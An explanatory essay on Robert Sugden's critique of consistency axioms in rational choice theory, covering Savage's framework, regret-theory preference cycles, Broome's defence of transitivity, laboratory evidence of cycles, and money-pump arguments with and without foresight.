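# Robert Sugden's "Why Be Consistent?": are transitivity and the other consistency axioms requirements of rationality?

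## What does choice theory mean by consistency, and what did Sugden ask about it?

"Why Be Consistent? A Critical Analysis of Consistency Requirements in Choice Theory" is a 1985 article by the British economist Robert Sugden on the foundations of the theory of rational choice. Economists and philosophers use that theory to work out how a rational person chooses between options. It rests on a few axioms, or starting assumptions, that restrict how a person's preferences fit together but not what the person wants. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water must also prefer tea to water. Such conditions are called consistency requirements, and Sugden asked whether someone who breaks them is irrational.

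Sugden (1991) gave a largely negative answer in *Rational Choice*, a later survey of the field. He concluded that economists have no adequate justification for treating the main axioms as requirements of rationality, at least if being rational means choosing good means to one's ends. The 1985 article appeared in *Economica*, volume 52, pages 167 to 183, according to the combined records of two bibliographies, RePEc's *Robert Sugden* and Exaly's *Robert Sugden publication by citations*. Neither gives an abstract. The arguments credited to Sugden below come from his later writings, chiefly the 1991 survey, which does not cite the article.

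Sugden moved from Newcastle University to a chair at the University of East Anglia in 1985, according to socialscience.international's *Robert Sugden*. In 1982 he and the economist Graham Loomes had published regret theory, which allows preferences that break the usual axioms. In this theory, the value of getting something also depends on what the rejected option would have given. The question of consistency therefore mattered for his own work, because if the axioms are requirements of rationality, the people whom regret theory describes are irrational. Sugden's second 1985 article, *Regret, recrimination and rationality*, began as a paper for a conference in Venice in June 1984. In a note to it, he wrote that he and Loomes had been discussing its problems for several years.

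### Savage's framework

Sugden examined expected utility theory in the form that the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He took Savage as the best spokesman for the conventional view because economists and game theorists still turn to Savage when they feel obliged to justify their use of probability and utility.

Savage described every decision in terms of states, consequences and acts. A state is one way the world might turn out, and exactly one state occurs. A consequence is anything that may happen to the chooser. An act assigns a consequence to every state. Suppose a stallholder at a one-day fair can sell either ice cream or tea, and a storm would cancel the fair. In one version of the problem, the stallholder gets nothing if the fair is cancelled, while in another the organisers pay £50 in compensation.

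| Act | Dry | Showers | Storm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f*: ice cream, no compensation | £100 | £10 | £0 |
| *g*: tea, no compensation | £40 | £60 | £0 |
| *f\**: ice cream, with compensation | £100 | £10 | £50 |
| *g\**: tea, with compensation | £40 | £60 | £50 |

Each column is a state, each row an act and each cell a consequence. Savage's theory lets the theorist write any consequence into any cell, however odd the resulting row, and then ask which of two rows the person would choose. The philosopher John Broome named this freedom the "rectangular field assumption".

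For Savage, to prefer *f* to *g* means that one would choose *f* if one had to decide between the two and no other act were available. He rejected introspection as evidence about preferences, so a stallholder's statement that they like ice cream is not evidence of a preference unless their decisions reflect it.

Three conditions on preferences matter most here. Completeness requires that, for any two acts, the person either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if *x* is at least as preferred as *y*, and *y* as *z*, then *x* is at least as preferred as *z*. It rules out cyclic preferences, such as strictly preferring *f* to *g*, *g* to *h*, and *h* to *f*.

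The sure-thing principle holds that a preference between two acts does not depend on states in which both acts have the same consequence. In the table, if there is a storm, ice cream and tea both bring in nothing without compensation and £50 with it. The possibility of a storm therefore gives no reason to favour either product, and a stallholder who prefers *f* to *g* must also prefer *f\** to *g\**. Sugden's survey concentrates on transitivity, which most people think is the most secure of the axioms as a principle of rationality, but he held that he could easily recast his argument to apply to the sure-thing principle.

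From these conditions and some more technical ones Savage proved a theorem. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, then there are a number *u* for every consequence (its utility) and a probability *p* for every state such that the person always prefers the act with the higher average utility, each utility weighted by the probability of the state that brings it about. For a finite list of states *s*, with *f(s)* for the consequence of act *f* in state *s*:

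*f* is at least as preferred as *g* if and only if Σ *p(s)* · *u(f(s))* ≥ Σ *p(s)* · *u(g(s))*

The sum on each side is the act's expected utility. For example, the stallholder might give dry weather a probability of 0.5, showers 0.3 and a storm 0.2. If, for simplicity, each pound counts as one unit of utility, then without compensation ice cream has an expected utility of 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 53, and tea has 0.5 × 40 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 0 = 38. Compensation adds 0.2 × 50 = 10 to both, so the gap stays at 15, as the sure-thing principle requires.

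Savage began with a person's pattern of choices and derived probabilities and utilities from it. If the stallholder prefers a bet that pays £100 if the weather is dry to one that pays £100 if it showers, then by definition the stallholder believes dry weather to be more probable. To derive utilities, the theorist gives £0 a utility of 0 and £100 a utility of 1, then looks for an event *E* such that the person is indifferent between £40 for certain and a bet that pays £100 if *E* happens and nothing otherwise. If the person's probability for *E* is 0.5, the utility of £40 is 0.5. The method works only because the theorist may construct such bets at will. The resulting probabilities are unique, and so are the utilities, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Maximizing expected utility in this sense means having preferences with a certain structure,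 which does not require the person to calculate anything.

Other versions of the theory start from prospects, which are lists of outcomes with the probabilities already attached. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) uses one of these versions in *Money-Pump Arguments*, where he defends each of the axioms of expected utility theory, namely completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence takes the place of the sure-thing principle. It requires, roughly, that the preference between two prospects stay the same when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no probability of getting them, however small, is low enough to offset their value.

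### Description, psychology and norm

How one answers "why be consistent?" depends on what one thinks the axioms are for. Some economists treat them purely as a description of behaviour. For them, a theory needs no support beyond predicting what people do, and if it fails, economists should look for a better one. They sometimes add that rationality has no content beyond consistency. Sugden observed that this makes "rational-choice theory" a tautology, because any theory of choice posits some pattern, and anyone who follows that pattern is consistent according to the theory. For example, a person whose preferences run in a circle exactly as regret theory predicts would be consistent to a regret theorist. Sugden remarked that his arguments would not interest a convinced positivist, who wants only prediction from a theory.

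William Stanley Jevons, the nineteenth-century utilitarian economist, offered a psychological foundation for completeness and transitivity. In *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), he supposed that all pleasures and pains lie on a single scale of utility and that every desire is ultimately a desire for more utility. Both axioms then follow without further appeal to reason, because any two points on a scale can be ranked, and if one point is at least as high as a second, and the second as a third, the first is at least as high as the third. But this justifies the axioms only if the psychology is true. Jevons admitted that it was a simplification and confined it to what he called "the lowest rank of feelings", which he thought sufficient for economics. Someone with cyclic preferences would be a counterexample to the psychology, but that would not show whether they were reasoning badly.

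From the 1930s, economists grew embarrassed by the old utilitarian psychology and tried to do without it. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had shown how to define a person's probabilities from their preferences over gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then gave the first derivation of expected utility from axioms. Savage drew on Ramsey's work and theirs, and saw the resulting theory mainly as a set of norms. Logic helps people find inconsistencies among their beliefs, and Savage wanted principles "as acceptable as those of logic itself" that would do the same for decisions under uncertainty. For him, the chief use of the axioms was "to police my own decisions for consistency".

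Sugden asks whether this normative claim is true. Evidence about how often people's preferences are transitive would not settle it, since people can violate requirements of rationality, as they do when they make mistakes in logic.

The comparison with logic is also harder to defend than it looks. If someone believes that Ann is taller than Bea, Bea taller than Cal and Cal taller than Ann, those beliefs cannot all be true. But a person can be disposed to choose *f* over *g*, *g* over *h* and *h* over *f* all at once. If such preferences are inconsistent, it must be in some other sense, which a defender of Savage needs to explain.

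Sugden admitted in 1991 that he found it hard to formulate a conception of rationality that fits Savage's theory, and he tentatively proposed one. On this conception, a choice is rational when the chooser can give reasons that single it out as the one to make, and choosing commits the person to those reasons. Two decisions are then inconsistent when no single set of reasons could support both. This gives Savage's talk of consistency between decisions a definite meaning, but the definition alone does not settle which patterns of choice a coherent set of reasons would exclude, and it does not imply transitivity.

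### Reason and desire

Economists usually describe their conception of rationality as instrumental, and they trace it to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. On this view, people can use reason to work out how to get what they want, but they cannot use it to judge whether they should want it. Hume wrote that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

Sugden took one argument for the view from the philosopher Michael Smith. It starts from a difference between beliefs and desires. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and a person should give it up if it does not. People try to satisfy a desire by changing the world, so a desire that does not match the facts is merely unsatisfied. Hume allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a false supposition or when the person chooses means that will not achieve the end, but he said that in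 both cases the fault lies in the judgment. If a man wants a drink and reaches for a bottle of vinegar, thinking it is wine, he is mistaken about the bottle, but there is nothing wrong with his desire for a drink.

The consistency axioms are conditions on preferences. If preferences express desires, a Humean has no standard by which two preferences could conflict as two beliefs can. Anyone who calls non-transitive preferences irrational would then have to trace them to a mistaken or inconsistent belief, or to a poor choice of means.

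Sugden's example for completeness concerns Jane, who has to choose between £10 for certain and a bet that pays £15,000 if a fair coin falls heads ten times in a row, a chance of one in 1,024. She wants the £15,000 very much and the £10 a little, but cannot see how to weigh a strong desire that is unlikely to be satisfied against a weak one that is certain to be. Savage's theory can describe someone who might take either option only as indifferent. If the certain sum rises to £10.01, Jane is as stuck as before, so she again counts as indifferent. By transitivity she should then be indifferent between £10 and £10.01, but she is sure that she prefers £10.01.

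Jane's responses do not fit the axioms, but Sugden saw no Humean ground for calling them irrational, since she has no false beliefs and has made nothing like an error of logic. Her desires do not give her enough information to settle the choice. She might admit that she took the bet because of how the offer was worded, and that she would have taken the £10 had the wording been different. She would then only be reporting how she came to choose when her reasons did not decide the matter. Sugden compared reason to the algorithms of operations research, which are useful for problems that happen to have the right structure.

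Someone who thinks a rational person should have reasons for every choice can still criticize Jane. Sugden granted that such a critic might see completeness as an ideal of rationality, or of autonomy, meaning acting on principles one has chosen for oneself. But he doubted that choices without reasons are "exactly irrational" and left open whether anyone can attain the ideal. His case against completeness is therefore strongest against economists who profess the instrumental view, as most do.

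Hume's own psychology doesn't support the axioms either. Sugden (2005), in *Why rationality is not a consequence of Hume's theory of choice*, pointed out that Hume explained how one mental state causes another by the association of ideas, and that such associations are liable to lead people to make choices that systematically break the axioms. Jevons, by contrast, could derive consistent preferences from a theory of the mind.

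### The money pump

Many philosophers nevertheless find it obvious that something is wrong with cyclic preferences. Adrian Piper writes that it "seems clear" that a cyclical ranking is inconsistent and an inconsistent ranking irrational. The best-known argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump, which goes back to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes. It fits the instrumental view better than an appeal to logic does, because it is meant to show that people with cyclic preferences do badly by their own standards, whatever they want.

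Suppose a person prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, and starts out owning *f*. A trader offers *h* in exchange for *f*, then *g* in exchange for *h*, and finally *f* in exchange for *g* and a small fee. The person accepts each offer because they prefer what they get to what they give up. They end up owning *f* again, minus the fee, and are willing to make the same trades again.

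## Can a person with cyclic preferences be rational?

A trader can exploit cyclic preferences only if someone already has them. In his 1991 survey, Sugden asked whether a person who prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f* has made a mistake before any trader makes an offer. He argued that they need not have, using an example from regret theory.

### A cycle from regret theory

The feeling behind regret theory is familiar from betting. Someone who bets on a losing horse becomes poorer, and may also feel pain when they compare their wealth with what they would have had if they had not bet.

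Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1991), in *Observing Violations of Transitivity by Experimental Methods*, set out the theory with a function Ψ(*x*, *y*), a number for getting *x* when the rejected act would have given *y*. The chooser compares two acts state by state and weights each number by the probability of the state:

*f* is at least as preferred as *g* if and only if Σ *p(s)* · Ψ(*f(s)*, *g(s)*) ≥ 0

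The function has to meet three conditions. Swapping *x* and *y* reverses the sign of Ψ(*x*, *y*). Ψ(*x*, *y*) increases with *x*. For any sums of money *x* > *y* > *z*, Ψ(*x*, *z*) is greater than Ψ(*x*, *y*) + Ψ(*y*, *z*), so one large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up. Loomes and colleagues call this last condition regret-aversion. If Ψ(*x*, *z*) always equalled that sum, regret theory would coincide with expected utility theory.

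Squaring the gaps gives a simple function of this kind. Count a gap of £10 as 1 and a gap of £20 as 4, with a plus sign if the chosen act pays more and a minus sign if it pays less. Now take three acts and three equally likely states:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *f* | £10 | £20 | £30 |
| *g* | £20 | £30 | £10 |
| *h* | £30 | £10 | £20 |

The comparisons come out as follows:

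| Comparison | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *f* against *g* | −1 | −1 | +4 | +2 |
| *g* against *h* | −1 | +4 | −1 | +2 |
| *h* against *f* | +4 | −1 | −1 | +2 |

Multiplying each total by the probability of one third gives +2/3, so the person strictly prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*. The cycle does not depend on using squares, because each total equals Ψ(30, 10) − Ψ(20, 10) − Ψ(30, 20), which is positive for any Ψ that satisfies regret-aversion.

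All three acts offer the same chances of £10, £20 and £30, so anyone who maximizes expected utility is indifferent between them. But someone who expects to learn which state occurred, and to regret what they missed, also cares how the acts' payoffs compare in each state.

The rule covers only pairs of acts, so it doesn't determine what the person should do when all three are on offer. Loomes and Sugden extended it to larger sets in *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*.

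### What counts as a consequence?

In the 1991 survey, the person with cyclic preferences is Cathy. She would choose *f* from the set {*f*, *g*}, *g* from {*g*, *h*} and *h* from {*h*, *f*}, and Sugden took it as given that these choices reflect strict preferences. On Hume's view, regret is one more passion, and reason has no standard by which to call it unreasonable. If regret affects Cathy, then what she cares about is having chosen *f* when *g* was the alternative, and not just having *f*. Sugden wrote this as (*f*, {*f*, *g*}). Her preferences are then:

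- (*f*, {*f*, *g*}) over (*g*, {*f*, *g*})
- (*g*, {*g*, *h*}) over (*h*, {*g*, *h*})
- (*h*, {*h*, *f*}) over (*f*, {*h*, *f*})

Six different items appear here, each of them once, and Sugden saw nothing obviously inconsistent in the list.

A defender of Savage can accept all of this and reply that Cathy never violated transitivity. A consequence can be anything that may happen to the chooser, so "getting £10 and regretting the £30" should count as a different consequence from "getting £10 and regretting the £20". Cathy's preferences are not cyclic when consequences are described this way.

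Sugden answered that Savage's theorem does not permit such descriptions, because the theorist must be free to assign any consequence to any state and to offer a choice between any two of the resulting acts. The description of a consequence therefore cannot include the event in which it occurs, the act that produces it or the other acts on offer.

If "£10 after rejecting £30" and "£20 after rejecting £10" were both consequences, Savage's framework would contain an act that gives the first in every state and an act that gives the second in every state, and Cathy would have to rank them. But nobody could ever face this choice, because someone who chose the first over the second would have rejected £20, not £30. Yet the theorist needs such comparisons to derive utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require similar comparisons.

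Both ways of describing consequences therefore create a problem for the defender of transitivity. If consequences are narrow, such as sums of money, they may leave out something that matters to Cathy, so there is no good reason to expect a rational person's preferences over acts described this way to be transitive. If consequences are wide enough to include regret, her preferences satisfy transitivity, but the theorist can no longer use Savage's proof that she has a utility function. Sugden concluded that, within Savage's theory, nobody can defend transitivity as a necessary property of rationality.

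A defender of transitivity who describes consequences widely can't derive utility within Savage's theory, but could still hold that rational people rank widely described outcomes transitively, and look for utilities elsewhere. Broome took this kind of route, arguing that preferences between options nobody could face make sense as judgements about which option is better overall. Sugden doubted that a preference means much when no choice could correspond to it, since people largely discover their preferences by choosing or imagining choices. Savage could not have used Broome's answer, because he defined preference by choice.

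### Broome's defence of transitivity

Another problem with wide descriptions is that they can reconcile any apparent cycle with transitivity. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome imagined a man, Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains that Maurice might defend himself by saying that staying at home looks cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering, but not if it was Rome. He therefore has four options, which he ranks from best to worst: home when he could have gone to Rome, Rome, mountaineering, and home when he could have gone mountaineering.

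Anyone can redescribe their options in the same way, even without Maurice's excuse. Sugden (2005), in *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, described Tom, who would take an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear and a pear over an apple. If "taking the apple when the alternative was an orange" counts as a separate option, Tom's preferences are transitive too. If theorists allow every such distinction, transitivity rules out no pattern of choices between pairs.

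Broome suggested two ways to stop this. We could treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require indifference between outcomes unless they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one. Either way, Maurice's defence succeeds only if it is rational to care about looking cowardly.

Both remedies require judgements about what it is rational to want. A follower of Hume cannot accept either remedy, because Hume held that no preference is irrational by itself. Broome concluded that the moderate version of Hume's view, on which only consistency matters, is untenable. Those who hold it must either allow any pattern of preferences between options that a person could actually face, or give up Hume's view altogether.

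Cathy's cycle is a good test of this defence. One might say that she should not care whether her £10 came with a missed £20 or a missed £30, because the missed money is gone in either case. But one might also say that a painful feeling is as good a reason to avoid an option as a loss of money. Cathy has no cycle if regret is a rational concern, because the outcomes then differ, and she is irrational if it is not. Whether she is rational therefore depends on a judgement about regret, and transitivity adds nothing until someone has made that judgement.

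Broome's defence therefore keeps transitivity as a requirement of rationality, but he and Sugden agree that it does not help economists who want to condemn cycles without judging anyone's desires. Broome also needs to explain which differences can justify a preference, since otherwise we cannot use his principle to decide whether Cathy or Maurice is at fault.

A weaker condition might be enough for rationality. In 2005 Sugden asked only for some explanation of why, from Tom's own point of view, the value of a fruit depends on the alternative. Cathy can give such an explanation, but Tom, as described, cannot. However, Sugden was discussing when preferences can serve as a standard of value, not when they are rational.

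The philosopher James Dreier proposed a similar condition, that Maurice is rational if he really cares how an option relates to its alternative. Maurice can check this by imagining impossible choices, such as whether he would prefer "home when I could have gone to Rome" to mountaineering.

Mamou objects that reasonable people can fail this check. Mauricette has the same cycle as Maurice, but for another reason: Rome makes her homesick if she knows she could have stayed at home. She need not prefer any version of staying at home to mountaineering, so she may fail Dreier's check even though her preferences seem as sensible as Maurice's. Dreier could extend the check to every option whose value might depend on the alternative. Mamou replies that people would then have to consider a great many impossible comparisons before they could claim to be rational. That is a burden, but it does not show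 that Dreier is wrong to ask what the person cares about.

### Aims, reasons and gaps in preference

In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?*, the economist Amartya Sen (2012) argued that it is, because nobody can interpret a set of choices as consistent or inconsistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's motives, objectives or values. He accepted that theorists have practical reasons to keep using consistency conditions, but held that any defence of these conditions needs an external reference.

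In one of Sugden's examples, which Mamou retells, a guest chooses between two pieces of fruit and leaves the other for the host. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple when offered the two apples. These choices form a cycle if we record only the fruit, but the guest's manners explain them.

Sugden tentatively suggests that two decisions are inconsistent if no single set of reasons could support both. This account fits Sen's argument well. One set of reasons covers all the guest's choices, and one rule produced all three choices in the regret example. But the account is very permissive. Tom could give "apple over orange, orange over pear, pear over apple" as his reasons, which merely repeats his choices. Sugden assumes nothing about what the reasons might be, so his account needs some limit on what counts as a reason,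 much as Broome's needs a limit on what counts as a different outcome.

Jane, by contrast, could not rank £10 against a small chance of £15,000 because she lacks reasons that settle her choice. Her case matters for transitivity too, because Savage inferred preferences from choices. If a person can choose without having a preference, choices that look cyclic may not reveal cyclic preferences, since something arbitrary may have decided each choice.

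Sugden (2005) discussed an experiment of this kind by the economists and psychologists Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec. They played participants an annoying noise and asked each one whether they would hear it again for a hypothetical payment based on the first three digits of their social security number. Someone whose number began with 356 considered $3.56. Participants then stated the lowest payment they would accept. Those with numbers above the median asked for 60 percent more than those below it.

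Sugden called such preferences "merely arational". He thought that if rationality does not require a particular price for the noise, there are no grounds for calling a price irrational just because an irrelevant number influenced it. But he accepted that these preferences are unstable and so do not express a person's considered judgement.

### Cycles in the laboratory

Psychologists and economists had evidence of apparent cycles before 1991. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a modest prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but put a higher price on the second. This pattern might reflect a difference between pricing and choosing, or the way experimenters asked for prices. Loomes and colleagues therefore asked only for choices between pairs of bets.

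The researchers recruited 200 people and divided them at random into two groups of 100. Each person answered 20 questions, 15 of which came from five sets of three bets, with different sets for each group. To reduce mistakes, they put most sets on a single sheet and let people revise their answers. At the end, each participant rolled a 20-sided die to pick one question, then played their chosen bet from that question for real money.

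In one set of three bets, *A* paid £18 with probability 0.3, *B* paid £8 with probability 0.6, and *C* paid £4 for certain. Under regret theory, a person can choose *B* over *A*, *C* over *B* and *A* over *C*, but cannot choose in the reverse cycle. If people had transitive preferences and made no errors, only those indifferent between all three bets could choose in a cycle, and they would have no reason to favour one direction.

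For this set, 16 people showed the predicted cycle and two the reverse. Over all ten sets, cycles made up between 14 and 29 percent of responses. Predicted cycles outnumbered reverse ones in every set, and the difference was statistically significant in seven. Counted by person, the results were:

| Cycles over the whole experiment | People |
|---|---|
| None | 72 |
| Predicted direction only | 98 |
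| Reverse direction only | 19 |
| Both directions | 11 |

Loomes and colleagues calculated that a split as uneven as 98 to 19 would have a probability below 10⁻¹³ if the two directions were equally likely. They concluded that random error could not explain the pattern.

That conclusion does not follow, because random errors need not produce both cycles equally often. In the set above, the most common answers fitted the order *C*, *B*, *A*. A person with that order would show the predicted cycle after one error, on the choice between *A* and *C*, but would have to make two errors to show the reverse cycle.

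Sugden reported in 2005 that people who face the same pair twice within a few minutes choose differently about 25 percent of the time. If independent slips cause these reversals, people slip on about 15 percent of answers. A group of 100 people who all had the preference order *C*, *B*, *A* would then show about 11 predicted cycles and two reverse ones. Loomes and colleagues found as many as 28 predicted cycles in one set, with only one reverse cycle. Errors at this rate could therefore account for part of the asymmetry but not for the most lopsided sets, unless people slip much more often on some pairs than on others.

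By 2005, Sugden counted transitivity among the principles that people systematically violate. Some economists replied that people correct such anomalies as they gain experience. Sugden judged the evidence mixed, since some anomalies become less frequent with experience while others persist.

The 1991 data also do not settle whether the cycles are rational. They do not show whether participants anticipated regret, or whether they would have stood by their answers once someone pointed out the cycle. Those facts would matter more to Dreier's check, or to Sugden's account of reasons, than the number of cycles. The data are more directly relevant to Jevons's psychological defence of transitivity, because people who weighed every option on a single scale would cycle only by mistake.

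### Which requirements can reasoning achieve?

Someone with cyclic preferences might come to regard them as a fault and try to reason their way out of them. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2019), in *A Broomean model of rationality and reasoning*, proved four theorems that bear on whether this is possible. They started from Broome's account of reasoning as a conscious process in which a person follows a rule to form a new attitude, such as a belief, intention or preference, from attitudes they already hold. Someone reasoning in this way can add attitudes but cannot remove them, and cannot start from the absence of an attitude.

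What such reasoning can achieve depends on the form of the requirement:

| Form of requirement | Example | Can reasoning achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone who holds these attitudes must also hold that one | Transitivity | Yes |
| Nobody may hold all these attitudes together | No cycles | No |
| Everyone must hold at least one of these attitudes | Completeness | Not without a risk of new conflicts, in almost all cases |

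(Dietrich and colleagues use "consistency requirement" only for the middle row, which is narrower than the usual sense.)

Their first theorem is that, for any theory of rationality, some set of reasoning rules achieves all the theory's requirements of the first form and never makes consistent attitudes inconsistent. Their second theorem is that no set of rules achieves any requirement of the second form, because someone who breaks such a requirement has to lose an attitude to meet it, and reasoning only adds attitudes.

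If a person prefers *f* to *g*, *g* to *h* and *h* to *f*, the rule for transitivity uses the first two preferences to produce a preference for *f* over *h*. But the person still prefers *h* to *f*. If they keep applying the rule, they end up preferring each act to both of the others. Their preferences now satisfy transitivity but are in a worse state than before. The first theorem guarantees that reasoning need not make consistent preferences inconsistent, but it doesn't guarantee that reasoning can repair preferences that are already inconsistent.

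Completeness raises a different difficulty. Jane could fill the gap in her preferences by adopting the rule "always prefer the bet to the £10". But the rule is arbitrary, and it would give her a cycle if she already preferred the £10 to some third option and that option to the bet. More generally, by the third theorem, if each attitude that would fill a gap could conflict with other attitudes a person might consistently hold, any set of rules that always fills the gap will sometimes create an inconsistency.

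The fourth theorem extends this to requirements that apply only under certain conditions, such as the requirement to intend one of the best available options. Dietrich and colleagues illustrate the theorem with Buridan's ass, which starves between two identical bales of hay. If its rules let it form an intention to go left or an intention to go right, the ass could end up with both, and reasoning could not then remove either.

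All the negative results depend on Broome's account. They no longer apply if people can also reason towards giving up an attitude, or from not having one. Some theories of belief revision already describe how people should drop beliefs that conflict. Even on Broome's account, reasoning may help indirectly, since a person might conclude that they ought not to prefer *h* to *f*, and the preference might then fade. But Dietrich and colleagues, following Broome, point out that no one has explained how such a conclusion could remove the preference through conscious reasoning.

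The theorems do not show that cyclic preferences are rational. Dietrich and colleagues consider it uncontroversial that rationality forbids many combinations of attitudes, and leave open which theory of rationality is correct. Their results are a problem for anyone who, like Savage, wants to use the axioms to police their own decisions. Such a person can discover a cycle by reasoning, but on Broome's account they need something other than reasoning to remove it.

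## Does a money pump show that inconsistent preferences are irrational?

If her cycle would cost her money, Cathy has a reason to get rid of it, whatever else she wants. Suppose she owns *g*, and a trader who charges £1 per trade offers her *f* for *g*, then *h* for *f*, then *g* for *h*. Her holdings would be:

| Holding | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g*, at the start | £20 | £30 | £10 |
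| *f*, less £1 | £9 | £19 | £29 |
| *h*, less £2 | £28 | £8 | £18 |
| *g*, less £3 | £17 | £27 | £7 |

The regret rule used earlier counts a gap of £10 as 1 and squares the gaps. By that rule, the first trade scores −1.21 in each of the first two states and +3.61 in the third. The total is +1.19, compared with +2 without the fee, so Cathy accepts. The next two trades have the same three scores in a different order, so she accepts those too. She then owns *g* again but is £3 poorer in every state, which is worse by her own rule than keeping *g*.

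The argument assumes that Cathy's preferences between two acts considered alone still guide her when the offers form a series. It also assumes that the trader can keep making offers, and that Cathy judges each one as if it were the only choice she would ever make, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. Sugden does not discuss money pumps in his 1991 survey, but his account of regret there gives a reason to doubt the first assumption.

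### Choosing from the whole menu

Cathy prefers *f* to *g* when *g* is the only act she would be giving up. If she knows that *h* is also available, she faces a different choice, and her preferences between pairs do not determine which act she should choose. She has no reason to favour any of the three, because each act beats one of the others by 2 and loses to the other by 2.

One simple way to score an act on a larger menu is to add up its comparisons with the alternatives. This gives 0 for each of *f*, *g* and *h*. If Cathy already owns *g* and would have to pay £1 for either of the others, *g* scores +1.60, *f* −0.81 and *h* −0.79, so she keeps *g*.

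In *Money Pump with Foresight*, the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz (2000) agrees that a preference between two options need not constrain the choice from a larger set. He calls a cycle benign if at least one of its options is still worth choosing when all of them are available, and vicious if none is. But the pump still works on a benign cycle, because the trader never offers the whole set, only a choice between two acts each time.

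Considering the whole menu once, at the start, is not enough either. Gustafsson describes an agent who does this and rules out an option only if she prefers some other option both to it and to everything she prefers it to. Of the four holdings in the table, this rule excludes only *g* less £3, so Cathy may set out to get *h*. But once she owns *h*, she can no longer have *g* for free, and she prefers *g* less £3 to *h* less £2, so she makes the third trade. To avoid this, she would have to keep taking into account options she has already given up. Someone moved by regret might well do so, since she can expect to look back on the *g* she started with.

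Sugden's way of writing Cathy's preferences raises another difficulty. If she cares about having *f* when *g* was the alternative, a trader cannot offer her that against *h*, so the pump is impossible. Gustafsson replies, much as Broome did, that outcomes differ only where it is rational to care about the difference. Maurice, for example, may rationally care about being a coward but not about the menu as such, and he could choose "home without being a coward" over mountaineering.

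### Seeing the pump coming

A trader who knows more than his customers can profit from them even if they are perfectly rational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore require that the agent know the whole series of offers in advance. She can then use backward induction, which means working out what she would choose at the last offer, using that prediction to work out what she would choose at the offer before it, and continuing back to the first.

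Suppose a refusal ends the trading. Cathy would accept the third offer, because she prefers *g* less £3 to *h* less £2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with *g* less £3, while refusing it would leave her with *f* less £1. She prefers *f* less £1 by 3.56, so she would refuse. The first offer is then a choice between *f* less £1 and *g*, and she accepts. She buys *f*, declines *h*, and ends up with an act she prefers to the one she started with.

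Rabinowicz shows that foresight protects an agent with cyclic preferences from the money pump, for cycles of any length and any number of rounds, as long as a refusal ends the trading. An agent who correctly foresees where the first trade leads will make it only if she prefers the final result to what she already has.

But a persistent trader can repeat an offer that Cathy refuses. In Rabinowicz's modified pump, the trader makes three offers in all and repeats any refused offer at the next stage. What Cathy ends up with now depends only on how many trades she makes. She prefers three trades to two, two to one and one to none, each time by 1.19. At the last stage, she therefore accepts whatever the trader offers. At the second stage, she knows that she will trade at the third, so she accepts because this means one more trade in total than refusing. At the first stage, accepting leads to three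 trades and refusing to two, so she accepts again and ends up losing £3.

Rabinowicz proved that the result holds for any number of stages, provided that the fees never reverse the agent's preferences. Cathy's rule depends only on the gaps between payoffs, so a £1 fee never reverses her preferences. 300 offers would therefore cost her £300.

This reasoning requires Cathy to trust her future rationality even after she has made an irrational choice. Sugden raised the same problem for games, where one player may have to predict how another would respond to a move that no rational player would make. Suppose Cathy predicts that she would foolishly refuse the next two offers if she accepted the first, but would accept both if she refused the first. Accepting the first offer would then leave her with *f* less £1, and refusing it would leave her with *h* less £2. She prefers *h* less £2, so she should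 refuse. Her foolish refusals would come only after an irrational choice, and Gustafsson thinks it implausible that rationality requires her to rule them out.

*A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) describes a decision problem in which foresight does not prevent the pump, even without this assumption. *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty) uses dominance reasoning to give another answer to the foresight response. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) presents a simpler pump that also avoids the assumption.

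In Gustafsson's version, the Upfront Money Pump, Cathy again owns *g*. The trader first offers to leave her alone for £1. If she refuses, the trader offers *h* for *g* without a fee, and if she refuses that too, *f* for *g*. The trading ends as soon as she accepts an offer.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | Score for accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: pay £1, keep *g* | *g* less £1 | *h* | +1.19 |
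| Second: *h* for *g* | *h* | *f* | +2 |
| Third: *f* for *g* | *f* | *g* | +2 |

Cathy would accept the third offer, so at the second offer she would really be choosing between *h* and *f*, and would take *h*. At the first offer she is therefore choosing between *g* less £1 and *h*, and she pays the £1. Yet she could have kept *g* for free by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson also describes a longer version in which the agent pays over $1,000,000.

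The argument only needs to assume that Cathy is rational, and expects to be, at offers she can reach without choosing irrationally. Suppose she could reach the third offer rationally. She would accept it, which makes it irrational to refuse *h* at the second offer, so she could not have reached the third rationally. Now suppose she could reach the second offer rationally. She would accept *h*, which makes it irrational to refuse the first offer, so she must pay at once.

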